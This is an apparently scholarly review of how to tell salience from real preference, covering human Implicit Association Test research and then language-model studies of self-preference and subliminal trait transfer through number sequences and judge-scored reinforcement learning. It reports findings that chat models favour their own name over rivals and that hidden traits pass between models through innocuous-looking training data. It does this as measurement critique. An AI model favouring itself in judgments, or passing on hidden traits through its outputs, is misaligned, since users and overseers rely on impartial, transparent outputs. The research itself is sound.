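Rothermund and Wentura (2001), in *Figure-Ground Asymmetries in the Implicit Association Test (IAT)*, proposed another reason why some pairings are easier. A participant sorting flowers from insects can look only for insects, pressing one key for an insect and the other key for anything else. Insects are then the figure and flowers the background, as in a picture. People tend to look for whichever category stands out. A category may stand out because it is unfamiliar, because it is negative and so attracts attention, or because its name is the less usual of two opposites. "Short" is an example, since people normally say that one thing is longer than another.

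If insects stand out against flowers, and unpleasant words against pleasant ones, the two categories that stand out share the right-hand key in blocks 3 and 4. A participant can then sort every word by one rule, pressing the right-hand key for whatever stands out. The rule fails in blocks 6 and 7, where each key has one category that stands out. The participant then has to identify each word's category before choosing a key, which takes more time. The delay looks like a liking for flowers, even if the participant does not associate insects with anything unpleasant.

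This difference between two contrasted categories is a salience asymmetry, which is narrower than concept salience and in one respect almost its opposite. In Rothermund and Wentura's account, the unfamiliar category usually stands out, so a concept that a person mentions all the time would tend to be the background because it is familiar.

Under the salience account, real preferences can still affect the score. Someone who dislikes insects may notice them more for that reason, and the test would then pick up the dislike through salience. But a category can stand out for many other reasons, and the score does not show which reason applied.

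### Varying salience and valence separately

To test the idea, Rothermund and Wentura first gave 16 psychology students an ordinary test with old-fashioned and modern first names. The students were 114 milliseconds faster when old-fashioned names shared a key with bad words, which psychologists usually interpret as prejudice against old people. The researchers then replaced the good and bad words with neutral words and meaningless letter strings. The students were still 72 milliseconds faster when old-fashioned names shared a key with the letter strings, plausibly because both categories stand out. They are unlikely to have associated old age with meaningless strings. The effect was significantly smaller than in the ordinary test, so associations may have contributed to the ordinary result, but good and bad words may also differ more in salience than neutral words and letter strings do.

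The same students responded more slowly when they had to switch from a word to a name, or the reverse. Switching slowed them by 98 milliseconds in the harder blocks and 50 in the easier blocks. This difference would be expected if the easier blocks let people treat the two tasks as one. The pattern was similar with letter strings, so people do not need valence to combine the tasks.

A second experiment tried to reverse the salience. Eight students practised pressing a key only for young names and only for bad words, and they earned points for speed. In the main task, the other categories had smaller labels, "not young" and "not bad". The students were 73 milliseconds faster when young names shared a key with bad words, the opposite of the usual result. However, the sample was very small, and salience was not the only thing young names and bad words had in common, since both had earned points.

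Rothermund and Wentura reported a larger set of experiments in *Underlying processes in the implicit association test* (2004). To measure salience independently of the test, they adapted a task from research on visual search. As Wentura and Rothermund explain in *Paradigms we live by*, participants see four items together and decide whether all of them belong to the same category. If letter strings hold attention more than words do, displays made up mostly of letter strings should take longer to judge, and they did. By the same measure, old names stood out more than young ones, negative words more than positive ones, and multicoloured rows of zeros more than rows in a single colour. When the researchers replaced the good and bad words in the test with the rows of zeros, participants appeared to associate old people with multicoloured zeros.

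They then varied salience without changing the associations. In one experiment, participants sorted neutral words by whether they were yellow or green. The first names were all in one of these colours, which made the other colour rarer and more noticeable. Participants were faster when old names shared a key with the rarer colour. Another experiment reused the 2001 practice method, with main blocks essentially like those of the ordinary test. Each participant had practised responding to one category of names and one category of words, and was faster when those two shared a key, regardless of any earlier associations.

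The last experiment instead varied valence and held salience constant. Participants sorted names as known or unknown, and words as positive or negative. The known people were all popular for half the participants and all unpopular for the other half. Both groups were faster when unknown names shared a key with negative words, and popularity made no difference. This is the most direct evidence that the test can miss liking altogether. But both groups saw the same labels, "known" and "unknown", and De Houwer had already found that labels matter much more than individual examples. A stricter experiment would have changed how people felt about the labelled category itself.

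Other laboratories found similar effects. In 2001, Brendl, Markman and Messner replaced flowers with nonwords, and participants then sorted insects more easily with pleasant words. The result was the same when the researchers presented the nonwords as positive words from an invented language. In 2004, Chris Mitchell had people sort the same two sets of things under different labels. One set was labeled as things that "can fly" in one version and things that "do not live in the water" in the other. Whichever set had the affirmative label was easier to pair with "good".

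### The exchange of 2005

Greenwald, Nosek and other defenders of the test replied in 2005 with *Validity of the Salience Asymmetry Interpretation of the Implicit Association Test*. They agreed that salience could affect scores but thought it implausible that it mattered more than what the categories mean. They relied mostly on earlier studies, which showed that scores differ between groups that should differ, such as vegetarians and omnivores, or people with snake phobias and people with spider phobias. Scores also correlate with people's stated attitudes. The average correlation was .24 in one review of 81 studies. For candidates in the 2000 American presidential election, it was as high as .86 after a correction for measurement error.

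They also ran two experiments. In the first, 30 students took the flower and insect test. Half saw the flower names in bright red and half saw the insect names in bright red, with everything else in black. If unpleasant words stand out, red flowers should have gone more easily with unpleasant words, and the usual effect should have shrunk or reversed. The effect was 384 milliseconds when insects were red and 440 when flowers were red. The difference was not significant (p = .49) and went in the opposite direction to the salience prediction. With so few people, the result is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the t value, runs from about 220 milliseconds against the prediction to about 110 in its favour. The experiment makes it very unlikely that red lettering could reverse this test, but it does not exclude a modest effect of salience.

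The second experiment examined differences between people. Participants sorted words for male and female together with words for self and other. Women scored 0.51 on average and men −0.48, as expected if the test measures gender identity. The researchers then measured how much male and female words stood out for each person. The salience account predicts a positive correlation between this measure and test scores, but the correlation was −.15 (p = .35).

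Greenwald and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mierke and Klauer in which participants sorted some shapes by colour and others by size. All the red shapes were small and all the blue ones large, and people were faster when "red" and "small" shared a key. When the experimenters made the red shapes large instead, the effect reversed, although red and small should have stood out as much as before. Salience is therefore not necessary for an effect. But the effect may have nothing to do with attitudes, since people presumably have no lasting association between red and small.

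While preparing the comment, Greenwald and his coauthors wrote to Rothermund and discovered that the two sides meant different things by "association", which neither had defined. Greenwald's side counted two things as associated if they shared any feature, so male names and male faces are associated because both are male. Rothermund and Wentura meant a link in a network of concepts, where thinking of one concept automatically activates the other. A stranger's face does not call up the name "Peter", so in their sense the face and the name are not associated.

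The difference matters most for a shortcut that Rothermund and Wentura call strategic recoding. A participant may notice that flowers and pleasant words are both good, ignore the four categories, and sort everything into good and bad. Rothermund and Wentura count this as an alternative to association. Greenwald and colleagues regard it as the same finding in different words, because the shortcut works only if the person classes flowers as good.

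Rothermund, Wentura and De Houwer, in *Validity of the Salience Asymmetry Account of the Implicit Association Test*, object that the broad definition makes the claim circular. Any two categories have something in common, so a researcher who finds an effect can always name an association that explains it, and no result could show that the test had measured anything else. They also want to know whether an evaluation comes to mind automatically, and a deliberate shortcut does not show that. Wentura and Rothermund cite a 2003 study in which psychopathic murderers showed a weaker link between violence and unpleasant words than other people did. The murderers may have felt less negatively about violence, or they may just have been less likely to notice the shortcut.

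The reply also criticises both experiments. Colour had no role in the red-lettering task, so participants could ignore it, whereas in Rothermund and Wentura's own colour experiment they had to sort by colour. Insects already stand out strongly against flowers, and red lettering may be too weak to overcome that. The correlation of −.15 can't show that salience is unrelated to the test, because the new measures of salience detected none of the asymmetries they should have found. For these measures, participants were told in advance which category to look for, which can itself change what stands out, and they saw eight words at a time instead of four. This is a fair criticism of the second experiment, but neither study supports the salience account.

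Rothermund and colleagues argue that test scores can correlate with what people say about their attitudes because liking and salience often go together in everyday life. Someone with a negative attitude towards Black people might choose to live in a mostly white neighbourhood, and Black people would then be less familiar to them and stand out more. In the 2004 experiments, a questionnaire about masculine and feminine traits predicted scores on the gender test, which were also related to scores on a version that replaced "me" and "others" with words and letter strings. Once the researchers took the salience of male and female words into account, the questionnaire no longer significantly predicted scores on the gender test. This supports their explanation for gender identity, but the correlation of .86 for presidential candidates would be harder to explain in the same way, unless the opposing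 candidate stood out to people because they disliked him.

### Familiar drinks and easily sorted words

Drinkers are a good test case because they usually report liking alcohol, yet their IAT scores tend to show a negative attitude to it. *A test of the salience asymmetry interpretation of the alcohol-IAT* (2006) examined whether salience explains this conflict. The experimenters varied how familiar the drink categories were, and the scores moved in the direction the salience account predicts. The scores also correlated with a visual search measure of salience. But greater familiarity did not reverse the negative effect, and how much people drank predicted their scores while the search measure did not. The study concludes that salience explains only part of the negative scores.

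Researchers also disagree about what makes a category salient. Chang and Mitchell suggested in 2009 that it is fluency, meaning how easily people classify the words. *Discriminating between the Effects of Valence and Salience* (2011) tested this in six experiments, using a variant called the split test that was meant to separate the two effects. In the standard test, the more easily classified category was easier to pair with pleasant words, other things being equal. In the split test, it was easier to pair with the more salient attribute category, regardless of evaluative associations. This suggests that the easier category is also the salient one, whereas Rothermund and Wentura usually expect the unfamiliar category to be salient.

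Both accounts can explain why familiar things go with pleasant words. In one, unfamiliar things and unpleasant words both stand out and share a key. In the other, familiar things are salient because they are easy to classify, and they pair with pleasant words. Under either account, a concept that has become very familiar could score as more liked even if the person's evaluation of it has not changed. For a researcher trying to distinguish concept salience from preference, this risk matters more than which category is called "salient".

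### Knowledge of other people's likes

Even if researchers could remove every effect of salience, test scores might still reflect evaluations that are not the person's own. Karpinski and Hilton (2001), in *Attitudes and the Implicit Association Test*, found no correlation between scores and the attitudes people reported. In one study, participants took a test on apples and candy bars and later chose between an apple and a candy bar. Their reported attitudes, but not their test scores, predicted the choice. In another study, exposing people to new associations changed their scores but not their reported attitudes. Karpinski and Hilton suggested that the test detects associations in the culture, where apples have a better reputation than candy.

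Olson and Fazio (2004), in *Reducing the Influence of Extrapersonal Associations on the Implicit Association Test*, turned this into a more precise objection. Extrapersonal associations are information in memory that does not contribute to a person's own evaluation. Someone with a severe peanut allergy may feel sick at the sight of peanuts, but still know that other people enjoy them and that a well-known brand has a smartly dressed mascot. During the test, they have to sort peanuts and pleasant things with the same key as fast as they can, and anything positive they remember about peanuts will help them do it faster. Fazio's definition of an attitude excludes such knowledge.

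Olson and Fazio thought that the usual labels, "pleasant" and "unpleasant", encourage people to think about what is generally considered good. Their personalised version used "I like" and "I don't like" instead, and removed the error messages, which imply that there is a correct answer. In their first experiment, on racial attitudes, the average bias against Black people was 132 milliseconds with the personalised version and 163 with the original. That personalised version also replaced words that everyone evaluates the same way with items such as coffee and football. A second experiment kept the original words, and the average bias was 167 milliseconds with the personalised version and 209 with the original. In two further experiments, the personalised version correlated more strongly with what people said about their attitudes and intentions.

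The differences were modest, and the one in the second experiment was no longer significant (p = .28) when calculated with a variation on the D score. Much of the effect remained under the new labels. *Comparing Versions of the IAT* also sets out the criticism that the personalised version's labels, such as "I like", lead people to rate the categories deliberately. That would make the test partly a questionnaire, which would explain why it agrees more closely with questionnaires. However, *Detecting Attitude Change with the Implicit Association Test* describes two experiments in which the personalised version seemed better at detecting changes in people's own attitudes.

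Nosek and Hansen tested the objection on a much larger scale, with 158 samples and 107,709 participants. They asked people how they felt about various things and how they thought the average person or the culture felt, then compared both answers with test scores. Scores were related to beliefs about the culture, but people's own attitudes accounted for this relationship. People also agreed surprisingly little about what the culture thinks. On race, their estimates of the average American's preference varied more than their own stated preferences. Nosek and Hansen conclude that an association belongs to the person who holds it, whatever its origin, if it influences how they think and act.

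This is strong evidence against the version of the objection in which people who know more about cultural prejudice get more prejudiced scores. It is weaker evidence against a version in which a piece of cultural knowledge shifts everyone's score by about the same amount, because a correlation only reflects differences between people. Questions about the average person's opinion also do not cover all extrapersonal associations, such as the mascot's top hat.

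### What the two sides now accept

By 2010 both sides accepted that salience can influence scores, and the test's defenders considered some of that influence useful. Greenwald and Sriram (2010), in *No Measure Is Perfect, but Some Measures Can be Quite Useful*, argue that strategic recoding contributes to the test's validity, because recoding is easier when two categories are strongly associated. They think this applies "at least partly" to salience asymmetry. They compare the test to a blood pressure reading, which depends on the time of day and on how nervous the patient is but still helps to predict heart disease. They think that redesigning the test to prevent recoding might make it worse.

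The defenders' argument works for predicting behaviour, because a score can be useful without having a single cause. It does not help much in telling whether a person likes something or merely finds it salient, since the defenders count both in the same score. Rothermund and Wentura's side recommends giving people a second test with the same target categories but with a neutral pair, such as words and letter strings, in place of good and bad. If the second test gives a similar effect, the first is poor evidence of liking. This control is simple, and both sides can use it without agreeing on what an association is.

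### Word-association tests on language models

Researchers have adapted the idea for language models, which have no response times comparable to people's. Mahzarin Banaji, who co-wrote the 2005 comment, helped run one of the largest such studies. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and asked them to write one of the names after each word in a list of strongly positive and strongly negative words. A model would show a preference for itself if it put its own name after "love" and its rival's after "hate", and no preference if it split the names evenly across positive and negative words.

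In the companies' public chat services, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 answered in their own favour on between 87% and 98% of the words. When the researchers used GPT-4o through its API, which does not add the usual system prompt, the figure fell to about 51% against Claude and 53% against Gemini. They suspected that GPT-4o had no information about which model it was without that prompt, so they supplied an identity. GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini on 94% of the words when told it was ChatGPT, and on 0.2% when falsely told it was Gemini.

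A system prompt that names ChatGPT also makes that name more salient, which could explain the result even if the model has no preference. Lehr and colleagues checked this with prompts such as "You are not ChatGPT", which mention the name just as often. If a mention were enough, these prompts should have produced an equally strong preference for GPT. They did not, and they often strengthened the preference for the rival. This control resembles the matched exposure in Fazio's rehearsal experiments, and it rules out the simplest salience explanation. The effect also appeared with an invented model called Kingo, so it does not depend on what models had learned about a name in training.

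However, the controls in the main article do not address a salience asymmetry. In the task, as in the human test, a model has to match two names with two kinds of word. If its own name is the more prominent one and positive words are the more usual kind, it could pair them for that reason. Telling a model which name is its own may change which name is prominent, and "You are not ChatGPT" may do the same by pointing to the other name. The model also writes its answers one after another in the same text, so its first few choices may set a rule that it follows for the rest of the list. That would resemble strategic recoding and could make a slight lean look extreme.

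Lehr and colleagues could easily use Rothermund and Wentura's control. They could replace the good and bad words with two kinds of neutral words, one of which stands out more, and see whether the model still consistently assigned its own name to one kind. They note that models' associations on this task resemble those that people show on the Implicit Association Test. But if human scores partly reflect salience, this resemblance does not show that the task measures liking.

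One result does look like an effect of familiarity. When the researchers used the names of company heads, the models rated Sundar Pichai of Google most positively, then Sam Altman of OpenAI, and then the less well-known Dario Amodei of Anthropic. GPT-4o favoured Pichai over Altman even when told that it was ChatGPT. Lehr and colleagues suggest that each man's fame anchored the results. The order could also reflect how well regarded each man was. Telling a model that it was a different model still changed the ratings significantly in three of the four comparisons.

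The best evidence for a real preference comes from rating tasks. The researchers asked models to rate a job candidate, a security product and a medical chatbot on seven-point scales, varying which language model the candidate praised or the product used. Rating doesn't require a model to match two names with two kinds of word, so a salience asymmetry is much less likely to affect the results. In 20 of 24 comparisons, ratings were significantly higher for the option linked to the identity in the system prompt. The differences were usually less than a quarter of a point, far smaller than one might expect from the word task.

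Performance on the word task is also a poor guide to decisions in other areas. GPT-4o strongly associates men with male-dominated jobs on this task, but earlier research cited by Lehr and colleagues found that it did not systematically favour men when choosing candidates for those jobs. A student model trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favours owls might write "owl" after "wonderful" and "eagle" after "terrible". An auditor would then need to give it the neutral version of the task, and afterwards check whether it also rated owls more highly.

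## Asking models to name a favourite

Most studies of subliminal learning use a simpler test than word association. The researchers ask the student model for its favourite animal, colour or city, and count how often it names its teacher's favourite. As when people choose a pizza place from memory, the answer depends on category-exemplar associations (such as how readily "animal" leads to "owl") as well as on anything that resembles liking.

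### Fifty questions and a count

Alex Cloud and colleagues wrote the fifty questions that many later studies reuse for animals. The ten that Blank and colleagues print all ask for a single word and a positive choice. Some ask for a favourite outright, while others ask which animal the model most admires, or "Which single animal speaks to your soul?" The varied wording guards against a student model that has only learned to answer one sentence. But it doesn't separate salience from preference, because a salient animal has the same advantage in every version.

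Researchers usually score answers by checking whether they contain the name of the target favourite. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes sampling 20 answers to each question and counting those that contain the animal's name as a whole word, singular or plural. Taking more samples makes the rate for each question more precise, but it doesn't broaden what a set of fifty questions about favourites tests.

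Some questions used to test for other traits are directly about salience. To find out whether students had picked up "love" from a romantic teacher, Blank and colleagues asked which emotion the model values most. They also asked "Which feeling is most familiar to you?" and which emotion the model returns to most. A model for which love was only a frequent topic could correctly answer "love" to the last two questions. For a pirate persona, they had another language model compare each answer with the untrained model's. This grader could count an answer as a hit if it used clearly more words such as "treasure" and "ship", even if the tone hadn't changed.

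A naming rate is also hard to interpret without a baseline. When van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the original animal experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, the untrained model named dragons more often than Cloud and colleagues had found. The rise after training was also larger in percentage points, though not necessarily in proportion. Training can change the rate even when the teacher has no favourite. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, where students learned from paraphrases instead of numbers, the students of a neutral teacher named elephants at a significantly different rate from the untrained model. Anyone who compared the elephant-loving teacher's students only with the untrained model would have attributed that change to their teacher.

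### Reading the probability instead

Researchers can also begin the student's reply for it, for example with "My favorite animal is the", and measure the probability that the animal's name comes next. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* reports that this probability changes earlier in training than the naming rate, and can change even when none of the student's answers name the animal. Amjith and colleagues found that students of owl-hating teachers rarely named owls as a favourite but gave that answer a higher probability than the untrained model did.

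The drawback of this sensitivity is that the probability belongs to one exact string of characters. Zhao and Zhong found that when they asked untrained Qwen2.5 for its favourite colour, it gave the lowercase answer "blue" an average probability of 0.02%. When they rescaled the probabilities of thirty lowercase colour names to add up to 100%, blue's share was 88%. Neither figure measures how often the model names blue, since it might write "Blue" or answer in a full sentence.

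A simple model shows why a gain in log-probability fits both salience and preference. Suppose training raises the model's score for "owl" by s whatever the question. Suppose it also raises the score by v when the question asks for something good, and lowers it by v when the question asks for something bad. Then s represents concept salience and v represents preference. The softmax function also divides by a total over all possible answers. If the logarithm of that total rises by n, the gain on a favourite-animal question is:

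gain = s + v − n

A gain of three nats could mean that s is 3 and v is 0, or the reverse. More questions about favourites would measure s + v again. The naming rate has the same problem because it depends on the same probabilities.

In one side experiment, which made no mention of liking, Zhao and Zhong told a teacher to keep the word "lion" in mind while answering, but not to mention it. They trained a student on the teacher's probabilities for two-digit numbers, then measured how probable "lion" was after the words "The word I have in mind is". It was more than 200 times as probable (a gain of 5.4 nats) as for a control student, whose teacher had an unnamed animal word in mind. This was a single training run, and they did not ask this student about favourites. But it shows that salience alone can pass through numbers, and that the gain can be as large as those they report for favourite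 animals.

### How a trait spreads to other answers

Most studies score only the trait that the teacher had. Zhao and Zhong scored every answer on a list of thirty, which let them see what else a student had picked up. They call the result a trait-transfer matrix. For a teacher with trait z and a possible answer z′, its entry is:

SL(z, z′) = average over questions q of log [ P(z′ | q) after training / P(z′ | q) before training ]

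"After training" refers to a student that learned from teacher z, and the average covers ten questions. The row for a teacher that loves emerald shows how much its student gained for emerald, green, red and every other colour. The diagonal of the matrix, where z = z′, contains the gains that other studies report. The matrix need not be symmetric, so an emerald teacher may raise "green" more than a green teacher raises "emerald".

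The study covers thirty cities, thirty animals and thirty colours, with each category sorted into six groups of similar members, such as shades of red. Zhao and Zhong trained students from five open models: Qwen2.5, Qwen3-VL, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo 2. Students from all five learned from numbers, and Qwen2.5 students also learned from other material, including chemical symbols, solutions to mathematics problems and Python code. This produced thirty matrices with thirty teachers each, or 900 cases in which to check which answer gained most. Zhao and Zhong trained each student only once, so the study doesn't show how much a case would vary if repeated.

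Some other answer gained more log-probability than the teacher's own trait in 678 of the 900 cases (75%), and by more than one nat in 418. For example, a teacher that loved emerald raised the student's log-probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". The teacher's trait gained the most in 25% of cases, compared with about 3% expected by chance among 30 possible answers. The students had therefore learned something specific, but often not specific enough to pick out the teacher's trait.

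In 508 of the 678 cases, at least one of the answers that overtook the teacher's trait came from the same group as that trait. To check whether this was due to a few answers that rise after any training, Zhao and Zhong subtracted each teacher's average and each answer's average from the matrix. In all thirty matrices, other members of the teacher's group still gained more than outsiders, by 0.03 to 5.84 nats. These broad patterns recurred across the five models, with median correlations of 0.46 to 0.72 for group averages, but the correlations for individual pairs of traits were only 0.13 to 0.32.

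Amjith and colleagues saw the same spread in their students. "Hawk" gained more than "eagle" in students of eagle-loving teachers, and "scarlet" gained more than "crimson" in students of crimson-loving ones. When they compared each student with the untrained model, the teacher's trait had the largest gain in only 5 of 30 students. When they compared each student with students of other teachers instead, the number rose to 17. Much of the apparent confusion was therefore a change that all the students shared.

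### Gains and final answers

Zhao and Zhong note that gains "do not directly measure absolute answer preferences", and several of their results show why. After training, the student of a teacher that loved scarlet gave "scarlet" 90% of the probability shared among the thirty colours and "red" 9%. Red had gained slightly more, 11.4 nats against 11.0 for scarlet, but it had started from a lower probability.

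The student of the vermilion teacher also had its largest gain for "red", but scarlet ended with 83% of the probability, red with 17% and vermilion with 0.0014%. Anyone who asked this student for its favourite colour would probably conclude that its teacher's favourite was scarlet. Using final probabilities instead of gains doesn't generally remove the spread. In the three Qwen2.5 matrices that Zhao and Zhong checked both ways, competitors scored higher than the teacher's trait for 64 of 90 teachers by gain and for 72 by final probability.

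An answer can also gain probability because another answer loses it. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 usually named blue as its favourite colour. After 43 of the 471 training steps, blue's log-probability had fallen in 29 of the 30 students, while most other colours had gained. Suppose a model names blue 88% of the time, and this falls to 50%. The other colours' combined share then rises from 12% to 50%, and each gains about 1.4 nats on average without having become more salient or better liked. In the simple model, this is a fall in n. Later in training, the gains became more specific to each teacher.

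Competition between answers can also hide a trait. Zhao and Zhong trained 100 students on numbers from teachers instructed to love two colours, such as blue and indigo, and compared them with a control student whose teacher was instructed to love two unnamed colours. In half of the pairs, the two colours had similar effects on the teacher's activations, and in the other half they had opposed effects. In 58% of the opposed pairs, one colour became a more likely answer than in the control and the other became less likely. In 34% of the similar pairs, both colours became less likely than in the control. Training can therefore make a colour a less likely answer even when the teacher was instructed to love it, so a low naming rate is poor evidence that nothing transferred.

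### Whether spread is a sign of salience

Either salience or preference could explain the spread from emerald to green. Emerald and green are closely associated, so if training made emerald come up more easily, green would probably come up more easily too. But liking can also extend to similar things, so someone who loves emerald will probably like other greens. Fazio suggests that people judge new objects by their resemblance to familiar ones, which would produce much the same pattern.

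The larger gain for "green" than for "emerald" is harder to explain as a preference, because someone whose favourite colour is emerald should like it more than green in general. But that person might still answer "green" if a stranger asked for one word, because it is the ordinary name for the colour. The size of each gain also depends on the word's baseline. The result fits salience slightly better than preference, but the difference is too small to decide between them.

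The spread may also begin in the training data. Zhao and Zhong measured how each teacher's instruction changed the probabilities of the numbers the teacher could write, and compared these changes between teachers. The more alike two teachers' changes were, the more their traits tended to transfer to each other, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.72 in twelve sets of Qwen2.5 experiments. If a teacher told to love emerald and one told to love green write nearly the same numbers, a student has little information about which teacher it is learning from. The student could then confuse two preferences as easily as two topics.

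A better test would use things that people often mention together but evaluate differently. If a teacher loves a football club, salience should spread to the club's main rival, because people often discuss the two together, but liking should not. Researchers could also recompute the trait-transfer matrix with the question "What is your least favourite colour?" Emerald and green should rise there too if they were only more salient, but fall if the student had come to like greens.

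### The margin between two names

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) compare one answer with another. Their student model writes lists of invented words or numbers, eight attempts at a time, and a second model, the judge, scores them. The judge is usually a copy of the student's original model that the researchers have made to love an animal, either with a system prompt or by fine-tuning. Each list's score is the log-probability that the judge gives it. Group relative policy optimisation then makes the student more likely to write lists like those that scored above their group's average. The student never sees text from a teacher, so the judge's love of the animal can influence it only through these scores.

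To see whether it does, Kim and Choi use forty incomplete answers to preference questions, each of which stops just before the name of an animal. For a pair such as sloth and lemur, they calculate the preference margin:

B = average over the forty items of [ log P(sloth) − log P(lemur) ]

Anything that raises both log-probabilities equally leaves B unchanged, including the term n in the simple model and a general increase in naming animals. But training can still favour one name over the other for reasons unrelated to the judge's animal. Kim and Choi therefore train two students from the same starting weights, one with a judge that loves sloths and one with a judge that loves lemurs, and take half the difference between the changes in their margins:

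S = ½ × [ (change in B with the sloth judge) − (change in B with the lemur judge) ]

This second subtraction matters a great deal. In one set of eight paired runs with a Llama model and number lists, the margin in favour of sloths fell by an average of 0.59 with the sloth judge and 0.77 with the lemur judge. Both students had moved towards lemurs, but S was about +0.09 because the movement was smaller with the sloth judge.

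Kim and Choi obtained usable results for 46 combinations of student model, type of judge, type of list and animal pair. They found a statistically reliable transfer in 18, always towards the judge's animal. The effects were small: an S of 0.035, about the average for the 18, means that the ratio of the two names' probabilities differed by about 7% between the two students. The students' own answers barely changed. Kim and Choi sampled and compared answers in twelve combinations. Choices moved towards the judge's animal in two of them, and neither result remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The sampled answers were also hard to score, because 22 to 25% of the untrained model's answers named both animals only to say that it had no preference. A rule that counted the first name would have scored these as choices.

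The margin does not remove the salience of a single name. If training changes the salience and preference terms separately for each animal, the change in the margin is:

change in B = (s for sloth − s for lemur) + (v for sloth − v for lemur)

A judge that praises only sloths could change either bracket. The margin also doesn't show which name's score changed. Kim and Choi therefore rescored all twelve animals in the study for several pairs. In one warbler–slug experiment, "warbler" stood out, as expected. In an elephant–tiger experiment, the difference between the two students was specific to "tiger". The score for "elephant" changed no differently from those of the other animals, so the positive S gives no evidence that the judge's preference for elephants had passed to the student.

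### Judges that love, hate or have only read about an animal

Kim and Choi tried to separate the judge's attitude towards an animal from the animal's name by changing the judge's system prompt. In six combinations, they replaced "You love" with "You hate" or "You have read about" for both judges in each pair. If the student acquired the judge's attitude, S should be negative with judges told to hate their animal, since each student would move away from its own judge's animal. The table gives the results for four combinations.

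| Student, lists and animal pair | S, judges love | S, judges hate | S, judges have read about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, syllables, warbler–slug | +0.023 | +0.002 | +0.021 |
| Llama, numbers, sloth–lemur | +0.089 | +0.016 | +0.026 |
| Qwen, syllables, otter–beaver | +0.038 | +0.053 | +0.002 |
| Qwen, numbers, shrew–cuttlefish | +0.021 | +0.009 | −0.006 |

None of the values for hating judges is negative. Transfer was reliable in five of the six combinations with loving judges, in three with hating judges and in two with judges that had only read about the animal. If love and hatred make an animal equally salient, the average of the first two columns estimates the salience effect and half their difference estimates the preference effect. By this calculation, salience accounts for more than half of the effect of loving judges in every row. But the estimates are noisy, and the last column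 doesn't fit this calculation well. In the two Qwen rows, judges that had only read about the animal had almost no effect, perhaps because a bare mention makes an animal less salient than love or hatred does.

Another experiment kept the names equally prominent, much as Fazio's rehearsal experiments kept exposure equal. One judge's prompt read "You like sloths. You dislike lemurs." The other judge's prompt swapped "like" and "dislike", so both prompts contained the same words. With such prompts, S averaged +0.018 over two Llama combinations (95% interval 0.000 to 0.035, p = 0.057). Preference may have a small effect, but this result does not establish one.

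Kim and Choi also fine-tuned judges on comparisons that always named both animals, reversing only which one the judge should prefer. The judges kept their preferences on new comparisons, which is better evidence of a preference than a naming rate would be. Yet they did not pass these preferences on to their students, while some judges that hated an animal moved their students towards it. Average S in three Llama combinations was −0.017 with the new judges, but clearly positive with the original fine-tuned judges. Balancing the names may not be the only reason for this difference, because the two sets of fine-tuning examples also differed in structure. Kim and Choi conclude that the direction of a judge's bias comes mostly from the animal's name being in its prompt, and much less from the attitude.

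### Pairing the favourite question with others

Researchers would learn more from naming questions if they asked about dislikes as well as favourites. In the simple model, the gain for "owl" on "What is your least favourite animal?" is s − v − n, where n may differ from its value on the favourite question. Measuring the change in the margin between "owl" and "eagle" removes n from the results for both questions. If this margin rises by 3 nats for "favourite" and by 2 for "least favourite", the salience effect is half the sum, or 2.5 nats, and the preference effect is half the difference, or 0.5 nats. A study that asked only about favourites would have attributed all 3 nats to preference.

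Log-probabilities are particularly useful for the negative question because they can show a decrease even when the count starts at zero. For example, a drop in probability from 0.01% to 0.001% is a loss of 2.3 nats, which is easy to measure. Researchers would still need control students, because fine-tuning on numbers can affect answers to the two questions differently.

"Least favourite animal" contains the words "favourite animal", so a student that had learned to answer "owl" whenever those words appear would give the same answer to both questions. This would look like salience. "What is the most boring animal?" avoids the shared words, but boring is not quite the opposite of liked, since someone may hate wasps without finding them boring. Asking several negative questions, such as which animal is the ugliest or which one the model would least like to be, would make the result depend less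 on the exact meaning of any one question.

A neutral request such as "Name any animal" should give the salience effect by itself. A rise in the margin on this request would not rule out preference, because people notice things more when they have accessible attitudes to them, and a person who loves owls may well think of an owl first. Comparing the request with the other questions is more informative. If salience is the whole explanation, the margin should rise by about the same amount on all of them. If there is also a preference, it should rise most for favourites, less for the neutral request and least for dislikes. A rise only on questions that contain "favourite" would suggest a habit.

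Amjith and colleagues have already asked something close to the neutral question. They showed students pictures of scenes and asked which animal or colour each one brought to mind. Each student's teacher had loved an animal or a colour, and all 30 students leaned towards their own teacher's trait more than other teachers' students did. When shown an image that gradually became clearer, most also named their trait while the picture was less distinct. Neither task required students to say what they liked, so both results point to greater salience in students that researchers would normally describe as having acquired a preference.

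## Asking models to choose between named options

A forced-choice question names the options and requires the model to pick one. Nedungadi found that recall affects the choices people make from memory, and naming the options removes most of that effect. A model choosing between "owl" and "eagle" doesn't have to recall either name, and "eagle" is the only alternative to "owl".

A salient option can still have an advantage. If the model has to write the animal's name, training that raised its score for the word "owl" also helps "owl" against "eagle". Researchers often avoid this by asking for a letter, since "A" and "B" have nothing to do with owls. Salience may still act indirectly, because the model uses the whole question to compute its answer and may give more weight to a word that training has made prominent. Fazio and his colleagues saw something similar when they laid products out on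 a table and people without strong preferences tended to favour the first row. Letters also create a new problem, because many models favour a particular letter or place in the list, whichever option it stands for.

The simple model used for naming questions extends to this format. Let v be how much more the model prefers owls to eagles, s how much more salient owls are, and b the advantage of coming first as option A. For the question "Which is better?":

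log [P(owl) / P(eagle)] = v + s + b, when the owl comes first

log [P(owl) / P(eagle)] = v + s − b, when the eagle comes first

Suppose the model picks the owl 90% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The log-odds are 2.2 and −0.4. Their average, 0.9, equals v + s, and half their difference, 1.3, equals b. Averaging the two orders therefore removes the effect of position and label, but not the effect of salience. To separate salience from preference, the researcher also has to ask "Which is worse?" in both orders, which reverses the sign of v and leaves s unchanged. If the average is then −0.3, v is 0.6 and s is 0.3, assuming that owls are equally salient in both questions.

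### Favouring a label and favouring a position

In most forced-choice tests, the first option is also option A, so a model that always picks the first option gives the same answers as one that always picks A. Swapping the animals cancels both biases but doesn't show which one was present. To find out, the researcher has to move the letters separately from the animals.

| Options in the order shown | Model that prefers owls | Model that picks the first option | Model that picks A |
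|---|---|---|---|
| A: owl, B: eagle | Owl | Owl | Owl |
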